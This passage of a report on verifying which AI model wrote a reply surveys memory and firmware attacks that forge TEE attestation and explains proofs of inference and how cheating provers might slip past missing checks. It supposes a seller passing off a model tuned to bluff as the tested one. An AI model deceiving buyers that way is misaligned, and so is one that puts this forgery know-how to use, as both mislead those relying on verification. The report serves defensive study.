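*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) found the same mismatch in blockchain networks. Server chips rely on the operator for physical security, yet many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. Some of these networks admit any machine, anywhere, that presents a valid attestation quote.

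### Physical attacks since 2024

Between December 2024 and October 2025, academic researchers published four attacks on the memory attached to a processor. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before storing it in this memory, and all four attacks exploited weaknesses in how the processor protects that data.

| Attack | Products affected | Reported equipment cost | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
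| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP and its predecessors | Under $10 | Researchers faked AMD reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Attack compromised attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Attack exposed attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and through them NVIDIA's confidential mode | Under $1,000 | Researchers forged Intel quotes and reused an NVIDIA report |

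ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the BadRAM figures from the researchers' own website. The Hacker News (2025) gives the costs of Battering RAM and WireTap.

These prices matter because defenders of enclaves had often argued that physical attacks need a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of this type of equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* mentions, but the machine's owner already has that control.

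TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM all exploit the deterministic memory encryption in current server chips. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and someone who can watch or redirect the memory traffic can take advantage of the repetition. Intel's older SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it protected only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues say the encryption was changed to protect up to a terabyte.

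TEE.fail is the most relevant of the four to model verification. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a quote for any software running on any computer, even without any protection. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, which let an unprotected front end for a language model pass attestation. According to a statement reported by The Hacker News (2025), they could "provide you with incorrect output, while still faking a successfully completed attestation process".

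A seller with such a key could forge a quote that passes all eight of the checks the buyer's agent makes. The quote would contain the right code measurement, a genuine GPU report, the buyer's nonce and the hash of the tested model's weights, even though a different model, tuned to bluff, wrote the replies.

The result on AMD's newest chips was narrower, because the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside the confidential VM rather than AMD's attestation key. That might still be enough for a cheating seller, who could use a copy of the VM's reply-signing key to sign another model's text and present it with a genuine attestation quote.

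### Attacks that need no hardware

Two attacks reported in 2026 don't require opening the machine. Tom's Hardware describes one of them, Fabricked, in which a malicious host uses motherboard firmware it controls to read a confidential VM's memory and forge AMD attestation reports. SEV-SNP is meant to prevent this attack, because AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. To see why this is serious, it helps to know how AMD ties its signing keys to firmware versions. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root seed s₂₅₅ and applies a hash function repeatedly:

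s₍ᵥ₋₁₎ = H(sᵥ)

Firmware of version v receives only the seed sᵥ. It can calculate the seeds of older versions by hashing, but cannot reverse the hash to get newer ones. If someone breaks version 10, version 11's key is still safe, and a verifier can reject reports from older versions. Whoever has the root seed can calculate every version's seed, and so can sign a report that claims any firmware version, including ones that AMD hasn't released yet.

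Shen and Qin told AMD about the extraction in April 2026. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's answer seems weak for anyone who has to judge quotes from Milan chips, since the operator chooses the firmware and can go back to an old version.

### What the vendors replied

In response to Battering RAM, Intel, AMD and Arm said that physical attacks are outside their products' threat model (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel decided not to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It pointed to a 2021 publication on the limited protection this type of memory encryption gives against someone with physical access. Intel also said that an optional integrity mode on newer Xeon processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM.

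TEE.fail, an attack that observes memory traffic without altering it, then worked against those newer processors. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the research doesn't change the company's position. AMD took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail. AMD plans no mitigation for either attack.

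AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the security processor, the part of the chip that signs attestation reports. AMD says the attack needs physical access and is out of scope, but it issued patches for several generations of server chips as an extra precaution. Shen reported this flaw too, but it is probably separate from the Milan work, because most of the patches came out before he and Qin first contacted AMD about that work.

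The vendors' position is consistent, and they published the limits beforehand. But a buyer whose counterparty owns the server can't rely on the quotes alone, because the companies that sign them don't claim that they hold up in that situation. Intel advises anyone relying on a platform to know how well its owner protects it physically.

### A leaked key compared with a faulty proof

After a key leaks, any false quote signed with it passes verification. Its signature is indistinguishable from an honest one, so the buyer sees no warning until the vendor revokes the key. Older quotes also become doubtful, because nobody can tell when the leak happened. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's user forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a processor's key months or years before a new owner buys the processor second-hand and installs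 it, then use the key afterwards.

A cryptographic proof has a stated soundness error. Song's target of 2⁻⁴⁰, for instance, covers the whole life of the service. Most such systems have no signing key for an operator to steal, although Russinovich and colleagues note that some depend on a setup phase that someone must carry out honestly.

The number describes the mathematics, however, and the software may not match it. Russinovich and colleagues point to the specialised compilers that translate a program into equations, and to the parts that cryptographers write by hand. If a programmer leaves out one necessary equation, the operator may be able to prove something false every time, and the buyer would get no more warning than with a leaked key.

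A coding error in a published proof system is the same for everyone, so any expert can look for it, and a software update fixes it. A leaked key concerns one machine that outsiders can't inspect, and the weakness that exposed the key may be part of the chip. The two approaches also handle random faults differently. In Russinovich and colleagues' example, if a cosmic ray flips a bit during the calculation, an enclave may sign the wrong result without detecting the error, whereas a cryptographic prover produces a proof that fails verification.

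### Patches and revocation

Patches work well against firmware bugs. AMD issued an update for Fabricked and raised the version number, so a verifier can reject reports from unpatched machines. A leaked root seed defeats this check, for the reason given above.

Patches don't help much against the memory attacks. AMD added some protection after BadRAM, but within a year Battering RAM got past the start-up checks for that kind of tampering. The Battering RAM researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw they used. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also said that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. An update can give an Intel machine a new attestation key, but the owner could extract the new key the same way.

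A key can be revoked only after someone discovers that it has been extracted. The researchers reported their own attacks, but a seller who extracts a key for profit has good reason to keep quiet. Even after a report, Sakurai warns, the vendor may take some time to publish the revocation. The revocation then affects only that chip, and the seller can buy another. The equipment costs about $1,000 and the seller can reuse the key across negotiations, so the cost per deal soon becomes small.

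### Trusted data centres and attested location

If the seller can't be trusted with the machine, Imamura recommends giving it to a host with no reason to favour either side, and suggests large cloud companies because they guard their data centres closely and often keep the addresses secret.

The buyer then needs evidence that the machine is where the seller says it is, which an ordinary attestation quote doesn't provide. The seller could claim to rent from a well-known cloud while running everything on its own premises. Several schemes try to provide that evidence by having someone vouch for the location or ownership of particular machines.

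| Scheme | Who vouches | Chips | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key for cloud providers | AMD, for each registered provider | AMD | Apparently open only to cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or someone signing for it | Intel | Default lifetime of five years |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator, through a separate security chip | Intel, in the prototype | 300 to 550 milliseconds for the extra quote |
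| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A group of organisations, by majority vote | Any with a readable identifier | Costly registration, including physical witnesses |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Trust in that organisation's site security |

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposed Data Center Execution Assurance and tested it on Intel machines in Google's cloud. Andrew Miller, who runs the daily tests of private inference providers, is a co-author. The design combines the CPU's quote with evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that measures the host machine. The buyer checks two roots of trust, one from the chip vendor and one from the data-centre operator. The TPM is also another component that could fail, and Sakurai cites an earlier attack on TPM attestation that did not require physical access.

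Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, is simpler. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate containing it. The buyer's agent checks the ordinary quote, then checks that the identifier in the vendor's evidence matches the one in the certificate. The additional step took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. (He works at Acompany, a company with a confidential computing laboratory, and his comparison with rival schemes favours his own.)

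Accepting quotes only from servers that a reputable cloud provider has vouched for defeats a seller who has extracted a key from a server in the office. The seller can still forge quotes with that key, but the vendor's certificate ties it to the office server's identifier, which no reputable provider has vouched for.

The protection depends on keeping the list of machines current, for example when a cloud company retires a server and the seller buys it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from Intel, provides no built-in way to announce that an endorsement has ended. The only automatic limit is the expiry date, which Intel's software sets five years ahead by default, though the draft advises organisations to choose shorter periods. TEE Anchor includes a revocation list that the organisation can update without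 waiting for Intel or AMD, but the buyer's agent has to fetch it.

A machine may also arrive with its key already stolen, as in Elod's example. Sakurai leaves this to the organisation, which should control its suppliers and may be able to reset a machine's attestation data before using it. Attested location also doesn't stop attacks like Fabricked, which require control of the firmware, because the cloud company has that control. A seller who rents a VM normally wouldn't, and would need help from someone inside the company.

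This is probably enough for the printing press, because the seller would have to corrupt a cloud employee or find an unknown flaw to gain a few thousand euros. But the buyer's agent must decide in advance which organisations it accepts. Otherwise, the seller could set up a company to vouch for the office server.

Attested location helps much less when the company under suspicion runs the data centre. An AI company might secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one on its own machines, and a certificate would still correctly show that the company controls those machines. Google's Private AI Compute is an extreme case because Google supplies the chips, servers and model. A customer who doubted which Gemini model had answered would have to trust Google for nearly every row of the first table.

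## How does a cryptographic proof of inference work?

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the machine that produced it, so it can help even a customer who doubts a company that makes its own chips. The company could run the prover on a computer it has opened and altered, and the proof would be just as reliable. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, in which the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

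A buyer could check an output by running the model again, but may not have the weights or the hardware. A proof system offers a much shorter test. The prover rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to the numbers in them. The verifier then tests the equations, encoded as polynomials, at random points the prover can't predict. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who changes even one number will almost certainly fail the test.

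### Turning a layer into whole-number equations

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of similar layers. Qwen2.5-32B, the open model Solberg uses as his main example for Sable, has 64. Each layer receives a list of 5,120 numbers for every token, rescales it, and multiplies it by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention step scores each token's query against its own key and those of earlier tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the layer mixes the values in those proportions. It then passes the result through several larger matrices and a curved function, SiLU.

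A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, but servers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after nearly every operation. The result therefore depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with batch size. One different rounding may change a token, and that token may change every later one.

Sable uses integers throughout because their sums are the same in any order. Each weight becomes an integer from −127 to 127 with a power of two as its scale, so 0.37 might become 47 with a scale of 1/128. Sable applies the scale once, after the sum, by dividing by a power of two and rounding according to a fixed rule. This integer version of the model sometimes gives different answers from the original.

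Each operation then becomes a condition on numbers, a translation that cryptographers call arithmetization. Suppose the layer has to divide 1,003 by 16 and round. The prover supplies the answer c, and the condition is

0 ≤ 1003 + 8 − 16c < 16.

Only c = 63 satisfies it. Solberg proves that every such group of conditions in Sable allows exactly one output for a given input, so numbers that satisfy all the conditions must be the real execution of the integer model.

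| Operation in the layer | Condition to prove | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by weights, comparing queries with keys, mixing values | Each entry is the right sum of products | Sumcheck |
| Rounding and rescaling | The remainder lies in a fixed range | Table lookup |
| Softmax and SiLU | Input and output are a pair in a fixed table | Table lookup |
| Additions and yes-or-no switches | An equation holds for every entry | Sumcheck with random multipliers |

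This division is common. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also builds on sumcheck and lookups, and *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses separate techniques for a model's linear and non-linear layers.

Once the model has generated a reply, the prover can run the prompt and reply through the model in a single pass, instead of one token at a time, and prove that each token was the right choice given the ones before it. Sable and DeepProve both do this.

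The prover commits to the weights and to the intermediate values it will need before the verifier sends any random points. Otherwise, the prover could wait for those points and invent values that fit them. The prover can reuse the weight commitment across replies, but each reply needs a new commitment to its intermediate values.

### Checking a matrix product by sumcheck

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. In the simplest kind, one chooses a prime number p and keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. Modulo 97, for instance, 100 becomes 3. Suppose a very small layer multiplies the activations A (the numbers that pass from one operation to the next) by the weights B:

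A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

C = AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The prover claims that C is right. To test this at a random point, the verifier needs a version of C that has values between and beyond its four entries. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and define

c(x, y) = 19(1 − x)(1 − y) + 22(1 − x)y + 43x(1 − y) + 50xy.

At row 0, column 0 this gives 19, and at row 1, column 1 it gives 50. It's the only polynomial that matches all four entries and is linear in each variable, and its name is the multilinear extension of C. The verifier can evaluate it anywhere in the field. At the random point (2, 3) it gives

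c(2, 3) = 38 − 66 − 172 + 300 = 100, or 3 modulo 97.

A and B have extensions too. Setting the row of A to 2 leaves a(2, k) = 5 + k, and setting the column of B to 3 leaves b(k, 3) = 8 + 2k. Every entry of C is a sum of products over k, and the same relation holds for the extensions:

c(2, 3) = a(2, 0)·b(0, 3) + a(2, 1)·b(1, 3) = 5·8 + 6·10 = 100.

This sum has only two terms, but in a real layer it would have thousands, and the verifier wants to avoid adding them up. So the prover sends the polynomial inside the sum:

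g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².

The verifier calculates g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, which matches the claimed value. It then picks a random k, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. If the prover was honest, this must equal a(2, 4) times b(4, 3), which is 9 × 16 = 144. The verifier has reduced a claim about a whole matrix product to claims about one value of A and one value of B.

If the prover changes the 50 in C to 51, the extension at (2, 3) rises by 6 to 106, which is 9 modulo 97. The correct g still adds up to 3, so the check fails.

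A cleverer cheat would send a different polynomial, such as 68 + 83k + 81k². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, so it passes the first check. But it agrees with the true g only at k = 4 and k = 5, so the forgery passes if the verifier picks one of those and fails for the other 95 choices. No forged polynomial of degree 2 can do better, since two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than two points. The false entry could also go undetected earlier, if the verifier's first point had x = 0 or y = 0, which happens about 2% of the time.

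Such odds would be useless in practice, so real systems draw their random numbers from much larger fields. Sable's sumchecks use a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. A sumcheck with n rounds and degree d accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field.

Each round halves the number of terms, so larger matrices need more rounds. A sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. Multiplying an m × k matrix A by a k × n matrix B takes about mkn operations. Once the prover has the product, the sumcheck takes it only about mk + kn more.

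The prover justifies the value 16, which concerns the weights, by opening the weight commitment. The value 9 concerns the activations, which an earlier operation produced, so the prover turns it into a claim about that operation. Sable's prover therefore works backwards, layer by layer, from the reply to the prompt.

### Softmax and activations by table lookup

Softmax involves exponentials, which don't translate well into low-degree polynomials, so Sable calculates them in advance and stores the rounded values in a fixed table. The prover must show that each input it used appears in the same row as its output. The same table, which has 2²⁶ rows (about 67 million), also lists the permitted ranges for rounding.

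Checking rows one by one would take far too long, so the prover uses a method called LogUp. Let a₁ to a_N be the values it looked up, and let m(v) be the number of times it used table entry v. If every lookup is in the table, then

1/(Z − a₁) + … + 1/(Z − a_N) = sum over the table of m(v)/(Z − v).

If the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the prover looks up 4, 9 and 4, both sides equal 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9). If the prover had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and the two sides would be equal at only a few values of Z. The prover commits to its lookups and counts before it learns Z. For a function such as softmax's exponential, the system first combines the input u and output v into one number, u + βv, using another random value β. A layered form of sumcheck then proves that the two sums are equal.

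To calculate softmax, Sable subtracts each score from the highest score in its row and looks up the corresponding exponential in a table. The highest score gives 1,024, and lower scores give less. A dishonest prover could try to change every share by claiming the wrong maximum. The prover must therefore point to a token whose score equals the claimed maximum, which prevents the claim from being too high. If the claim were too low, some difference would be negative, and the table has no negative inputs. The layer then adds up the exponentials and divides each by the total, using a second table to look up the reciprocal.

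### Keeping values below the modulus

Numbers that differ by a multiple of p are equal in the finite field. In the worked example, 147 and 50 have the same remainder when divided by p, so a prover could put 147 in C and pass every check.

Rounding is especially easy to exploit. Suppose the layer divides 19 by 4, which rounds to 5. The condition is that the rounded result, c, must put 19 + 2 − 4c between 0 and 3. But c = 78 also works modulo 97, because 21 − 312 is −291, which is −3 × 97 and so counts as 0. The seller could therefore claim that 19 divided by 4 rounds to 78. A second condition that limits c to, say, 20 or less rules this out.

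Sable's prime p is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.13 billion. Numbers of this size fit in one machine word, which makes the prover fast, but some of a transformer's sums come close to the limit. According to Solberg, an exact sum in one of the ordinary linear layers has at most 2¹⁵ products, each no larger than 127², so it stays below 2²⁹. A softmax total over 2²⁰ tokens can reach 2³⁰. When the attention layer mixes values, Sable splits the sum into blocks of 4,096 tokens to keep each block below 2²⁹. Solberg shows that no condition in the system can wrap around p.

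Small oversights can let false values pass the proof's checks. Sable's rescaling step expresses a sum of squares as a power of two times a number in a fixed range. Without an extra limit, a sum of 130,050 would have had a second, false solution, because 130,050 × 2¹⁴ is exactly p + 32,767, and 32,767 lies in the permitted range. Elsewhere in the system, a randomized search during development found forged values that passed until Solberg added a missing bound.

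LogUp has a similar weakness. If a prover looks up the same forbidden value p times, that value contributes p/(Z − a), which is zero in the field. In Sable, a reply with a long enough context requires more than 300p lookups, so the system divides them into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

Larger fields make all this easier, but each operation in them takes more computation. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field, and the older systems zkLLM and zkGPT use fields so large that one element can hold any intermediate value.

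### Opening the commitments

The sumcheck ended with a claim that b(4, 3) = 16. The verifier doesn't have B, so it must check this claim against the commitment. A polynomial commitment lets the prover prove the value of a committed polynomial at one point without sending the whole polynomial.

Sable first lengthens each list of numbers with a Reed–Solomon code. For example, it treats the list 5, 6, 7, 8 as the polynomial 5 + 6X + 7X² + 8X³ and evaluates it at eight points. Two different lists of four can agree at no more than three of those points, so changing one weight changes at least five of the eight values. The prover then hashes the encoded values in groups, hashes those hashes together, and repeats this until only a few remain. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and it allows the prover to reveal any one group later and show that it was part of the original commitment.

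To evaluate the list, the prover repeatedly folds it in half. Each fold uses a number r and replaces each neighbouring pair (u, v) with (1 − r)u + rv. Folding 5, 6, 7, 8 with r = 3 gives 8 and 10, and folding those with r = 4 gives 16, which is b(4, 3). The prover folds the encoding along with the list. Each new encoded value depends on only two old ones, so the verifier can check the folding at random positions.

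The folding numbers must also be unpredictable. BaseFold, the method Sable uses, runs one more sumcheck to turn the claim at (4, 3) into a claim at a freshly drawn point, and folds with that point's coordinates. Sable checks 153 positions. An encoding too far from any valid one passes each check with probability at most about 0.717, so it passes all 153 at most about once in 10²² attempts. The prover combines the claims about all layers and opens them together at the end.

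### Removing the conversation

So far the verifier has had to send the prover random numbers during the proof. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this exchange. The prover hashes everything it has sent up to that point and uses the result as the next random number. The verifier later repeats the hashing to check each number. The proof becomes a single file, which the buyer's agent can check, store, and show to an arbitrator months later.

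The prover must commit to the polynomial before learning k. A prover who knew in advance that k would be 4 could send the forged polynomial 68 + 83k + 81k² and pass. With Fiat–Shamir, k depends on the hash of the polynomial, so changing the polynomial also changes k. If a program omits something from the hash, the prover can alter that part afterwards. Sable first hashes the model commitment, prompt, reply and nonce, then hashes every later message before drawing a number that tests it.

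A cheating prover can still try many forgeries in private and submit only one that works. In the example modulo 97, about one attempt in 48 would succeed. The prover's overall chance of success can therefore be as high as the error of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. Sable's error is about 2⁻¹⁰³ for each evaluation of the hash, so an attacker making 2⁶⁴ evaluations would succeed with a probability of roughly one in 700 billion. That is close to Song's target for the same number of attempts. Sable's figure includes the effect of a deliberate delay, in which the prover must solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes before it learns which positions the verifier will check.

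### How masking hides the weights

A proof can be sound and still give away the model. Every Sable proof opens each encoded column of weights at 153 random places, with four values at each. A column of 2²³ weights has an encoding of 2²⁴ values, and any half of them is enough to calculate the rest. A client who keeps T proofs holds, on average, a share of

1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

of the encoding. This reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs, at which point the client can recover all the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable as built only for open models. The same leak affects customers, because a proof that covers several conversations reveals intermediate values from all of them. The client also has to see every token of the input, so a seller with a private prompt can't use Sable in its present form.

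Masking prevents such leaks by mixing random numbers into what the verifier sees. Suppose a secret weight is 5. The prover picks a random number, say 40, and commits to the line f(X) = 5 + 40X modulo 97, which the verifier may open anywhere except at X = 0. One opening, f(3) = 28, reveals nothing about the weight, because every possible weight has exactly one slope that would produce 28. A second opening, f(4) = 68, would reveal the slope and therefore the weight. A real system adds enough random numbers to cover all the openings it allows.

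This is probably why FlashProve's commitment can be used for only a limited number of batches. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the provider then has to prepare the model again.

The sumcheck messages also need masks, since g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k² depends on the weights. In one standard method, the prover first commits to a random polynomial, such as h(k) = 11 + 30k + 7k², and states that h(0) + h(1) = 59. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, say 5, and they run the check on g + 5h, which is 95 + 71k + 37k² modulo 97. Its values at 0 and 1 sum to 7 modulo 97, which matches 3 + 5 × 59. The verifier can confirm this total but can't separate g from h. A false total for g would pass only if an error in h's total cancelled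 it, and the prover can't arrange that without knowing the multiplier in advance. The final values, 9 and 16 in the example, need further masks.

Masking protects only the information in the proof itself. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns, according to Infobae, that the time taken to produce a proof might also reveal information about the weights. A provider could reduce that risk by releasing proofs on a fixed schedule. Song's system also aims to hide the private prompt and hidden reasoning, so it would suit the seller of the press better, but it too reveals the model's rough dimensions.

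### What the buyer still has to trust

No chip maker or data-centre operator appears in this account, but the buyer still relies on some mathematics and on a few people.

Sable and FlashProve both depend on hash functions. A prover who could find two inputs with the same hash could commit to one set of numbers and later open another. Fiat–Shamir also requires the hash of each new input to behave like a fresh random number. Cryptographers generally accept this as an idealization, but nobody can prove it for a real hash function. Sable uses the core of a well-known hash function, BLAKE3, in an arrangement that Solberg designed and that isn't part of the BLAKE3 standard. He argues that this arrangement is safe under the same assumptions.

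Other systems, including zkLLM, use commitments based on elliptic curves and assume that certain problems about those curves are hard to solve. Some of these commitments need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret random numbers, publishes values calculated from them, and destroys the originals. Anyone who keeps a copy of the secret numbers can forge proofs. Hash-based commitments like Sable's don't need a trusted setup, and neither does the framework in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025).

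The security analysis may contain a mistake. Solberg says he knows of no published theorem that covers the exact combination of techniques in Sable's commitment, so he combines several existing theorems. The step that relies on this argument has an error of about 2⁻¹⁶⁴, far below the weakest step's 2⁻¹⁰³, so a small flaw in the argument would probably not matter.

The buyer also relies on whoever publishes the model commitment. In Sable, the same source must also publish a hash of the rounding rules and tables, because a seller that supplied the tables could alter softmax without changing any weights.

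Sable's guarantee against wrapping assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model, but when the weights are closed, the party that calculates the commitment may be the one under suspicion, and a few oversized weights could undermine all the later conditions. Solberg says one extra proof per model release would fix this, but he hasn't built it. A laboratory that has the weights could also check them and calculate the commitment itself.

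Finally, the buyer relies on the program that checks the proof. If the program fails to check a condition, the mistake is easy to overlook because honest proofs pass either way. Sable, for instance, selects one element of a row with a series of switches, each of which must be 0 or 1. If the program didn't check this, a prover could set a switch to another number and give the selected element any value it chose.

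### What FlashProve's formal proofs cover

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. FlashProve's developers used it to prove that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes three programs in the release: the prover, a fast verifier in C++, and a slow verifier in Lean.

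The formal proofs establish that the Lean verifier accepts only statements to which the soundness theorem applies. The C++ verifier, meant for everyday use, has no such guarantee. It agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof, which is good evidence against common bugs, but a cheating seller would look for an unusual proof that nobody tested. The buyer's agent could use the C++ verifier during the negotiation and run the Lean one before paying.

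Even the Lean verifier requires some trust. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person has to judge whether the theorem means what the paper claims. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system, but it provides a visual tool to help people compare them.

Assumptions can also enter a proof as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation found four explicit axioms in the Lean proofs for SP1, a general-purpose proof system. A theorem that depends on an axiom is only as reliable as that axiom, and a contradictory axiom would make any statement provable. Song reports 28 Lean modules for his own system, with no unfinished proofs and only Lean's standard axioms. The modules include executable verifiers, but outside readers still have to judge whether his theorems are the right ones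 to prove.

Formal checking finds errors that people miss. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct, the company behind SP1, describes one found in 30 pages of dense mathematics. The company had claimed that a protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that proofs reveal nothing. The protocol was only statistically zero-knowledge, which allows a very small leak, and even this weaker guarantee held only if the verifier followed the rules.

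Fast verifiers may eventually be able to carry the same guarantee. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate production code from the programming language Rust into Lean and have AI systems write the proofs, which Lean then checks. FlashProve's fast verifier is written in C++, so its developers would need a similar translator for C++ or would have to rewrite the verifier in Rust.

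The formal proofs don't cover FlashProve's prover either, but this matters less to the buyer than to the provider, because soundness already allows for a faulty or malicious prover. A bug in the prover could make the provider's honest replies fail verification. If the prover reused a mask or generated one badly, the proofs could leak the provider's weights while still passing every check.

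## How large a model can be proved today, and at what cost?

The prover does nearly all the work in a cryptographic proof. In November 2026 Anthropic reported using a single GPU to produce proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). FlashProve needed roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software takes to read the same text. Solberg reported proofs for 32-billion-parameter models at 41 to 50 times the cost of running them, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

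A few cents is negligible to the buyer of a printing press who wants to know whether to trust a 9,000-euro bid. But a company that handles millions of requests a day would need many times its current hardware to prove every reply.

### Earlier systems

Cryptographic proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, according to FAR.AI's summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In a talk at the workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups had narrowed the gap over the previous two years.

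zkLLM, from 2024, proved models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per inference. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388.3 seconds, a verification time of 2.36 seconds and a proof of only 183 kilobytes. Elliptic-curve commitments keep zkLLM's proofs short but make its prover slow. Sable and FlashProve commit with hashes instead, and their proofs are at least a hundred times larger.

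zkGPT (2025) worked on a much smaller model, GPT-2, and took about 22 seconds on a CPU. DeepProve (2026) set out to cover every token of a reply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports independent measurements of several provers. In one test, a CPU with 24 threads proved a 0.27-billion-parameter model at 57.1 tokens per minute, 0.89 times the rate reported before. That is reasonably close, but the speed is about one token per second for a model more than a thousand times smaller than Maverick.

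VerInf produced proofs for Maverick before FlashProve did. According to Infobae's account of Anthropic's technical report, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens. FlashProve would need about nine seconds, making it over 5,000 times as fast if the hardware was comparable. A competitor reported the VerInf figure, so it deserves some caution, but FlashProve would still be much faster even if the figure were far off.

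### FlashProve

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores.

Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model in which each token passes through only some of the specialised blocks. A token uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters, so FlashProve has less arithmetic to prove per token than it would for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. The other parameters still take up space. The prover streams the weights through the GPU in pieces the size of a layer, and needs about 290 GB of memory on the host machine. (Solberg puts it at 260 GB.)

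FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second is for batches of 24 requests proved together, each with a window of 1,024 tokens. A batch therefore contains 24,576 tokens and takes about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. That averages a little over nine seconds of GPU time per request, but a customer can't get a single proof in nine seconds at that efficiency.

Most of those tokens are also input that the proof takes as given. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the main benchmark checked one generated token per request. Such a proof shows that the committed model would have chosen a particular token after the preceding text. The seller of the press could have a different model write "another customer has offered 9,000 euros", then prove only that the tested model would have ended the sentence with a full stop.

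FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, though by a looser rule than the one it applies to a single token. Anthropic's researchers found no measurable difference in speed between the two checks, according to Ticong. This makes sense because the prover must process the whole window either way, and comparing more of the results with the reply adds very little work. The buyer's agent should therefore insist on the full check.

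Each proof is 18.78 MB. The fast verifier takes 17 seconds with 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds with one. Because extra threads hardly help, a buyer with many proofs to check would do better to run several verifiers in parallel. Even 17 seconds is much longer than a large GPU server would need to run the model on the same text.

The provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights before serving any requests. One commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, which would take a single GPU more than four years at nine seconds each, so the setup time is negligible. A service with a thousand proving GPUs would reach that limit in under two days. The 39 minutes would still hardly matter, but clients would need a new 6.5 MB commitment each time, and somebody they trust would presumably have to confirm that it is to the same weights as the old one.

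FlashProve is open source, so others can test these figures. It is an unmaintained research artifact, according to its repository, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial Claude services.

### Sable

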